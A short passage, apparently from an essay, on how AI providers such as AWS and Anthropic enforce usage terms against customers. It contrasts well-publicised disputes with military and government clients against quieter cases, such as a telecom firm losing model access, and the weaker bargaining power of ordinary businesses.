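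These conflicts are unrepresentative of ordinary business use. Two of the customers were military organisations, a third was a national government, and the flaw in Fable 5 mattered so much because of what the underlying model could do. The conflicts became famous because they reached the courts or the newspapers. Other cases end without a fight, as when a telecommunications company quietly lost access to Mythos, and the public rarely hears of them.

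Most businesses also have far less bargaining power than the Pentagon. An insurer that AWS threatens to suspend cannot designate Amazon a supply chain risk, and it probably can't get a contract that forbids suspension. Three news organisations are also much less likely to investigate it. But if AWS or Anthropic did learn of a violation, either could bear the consequences of confronting the insurer.
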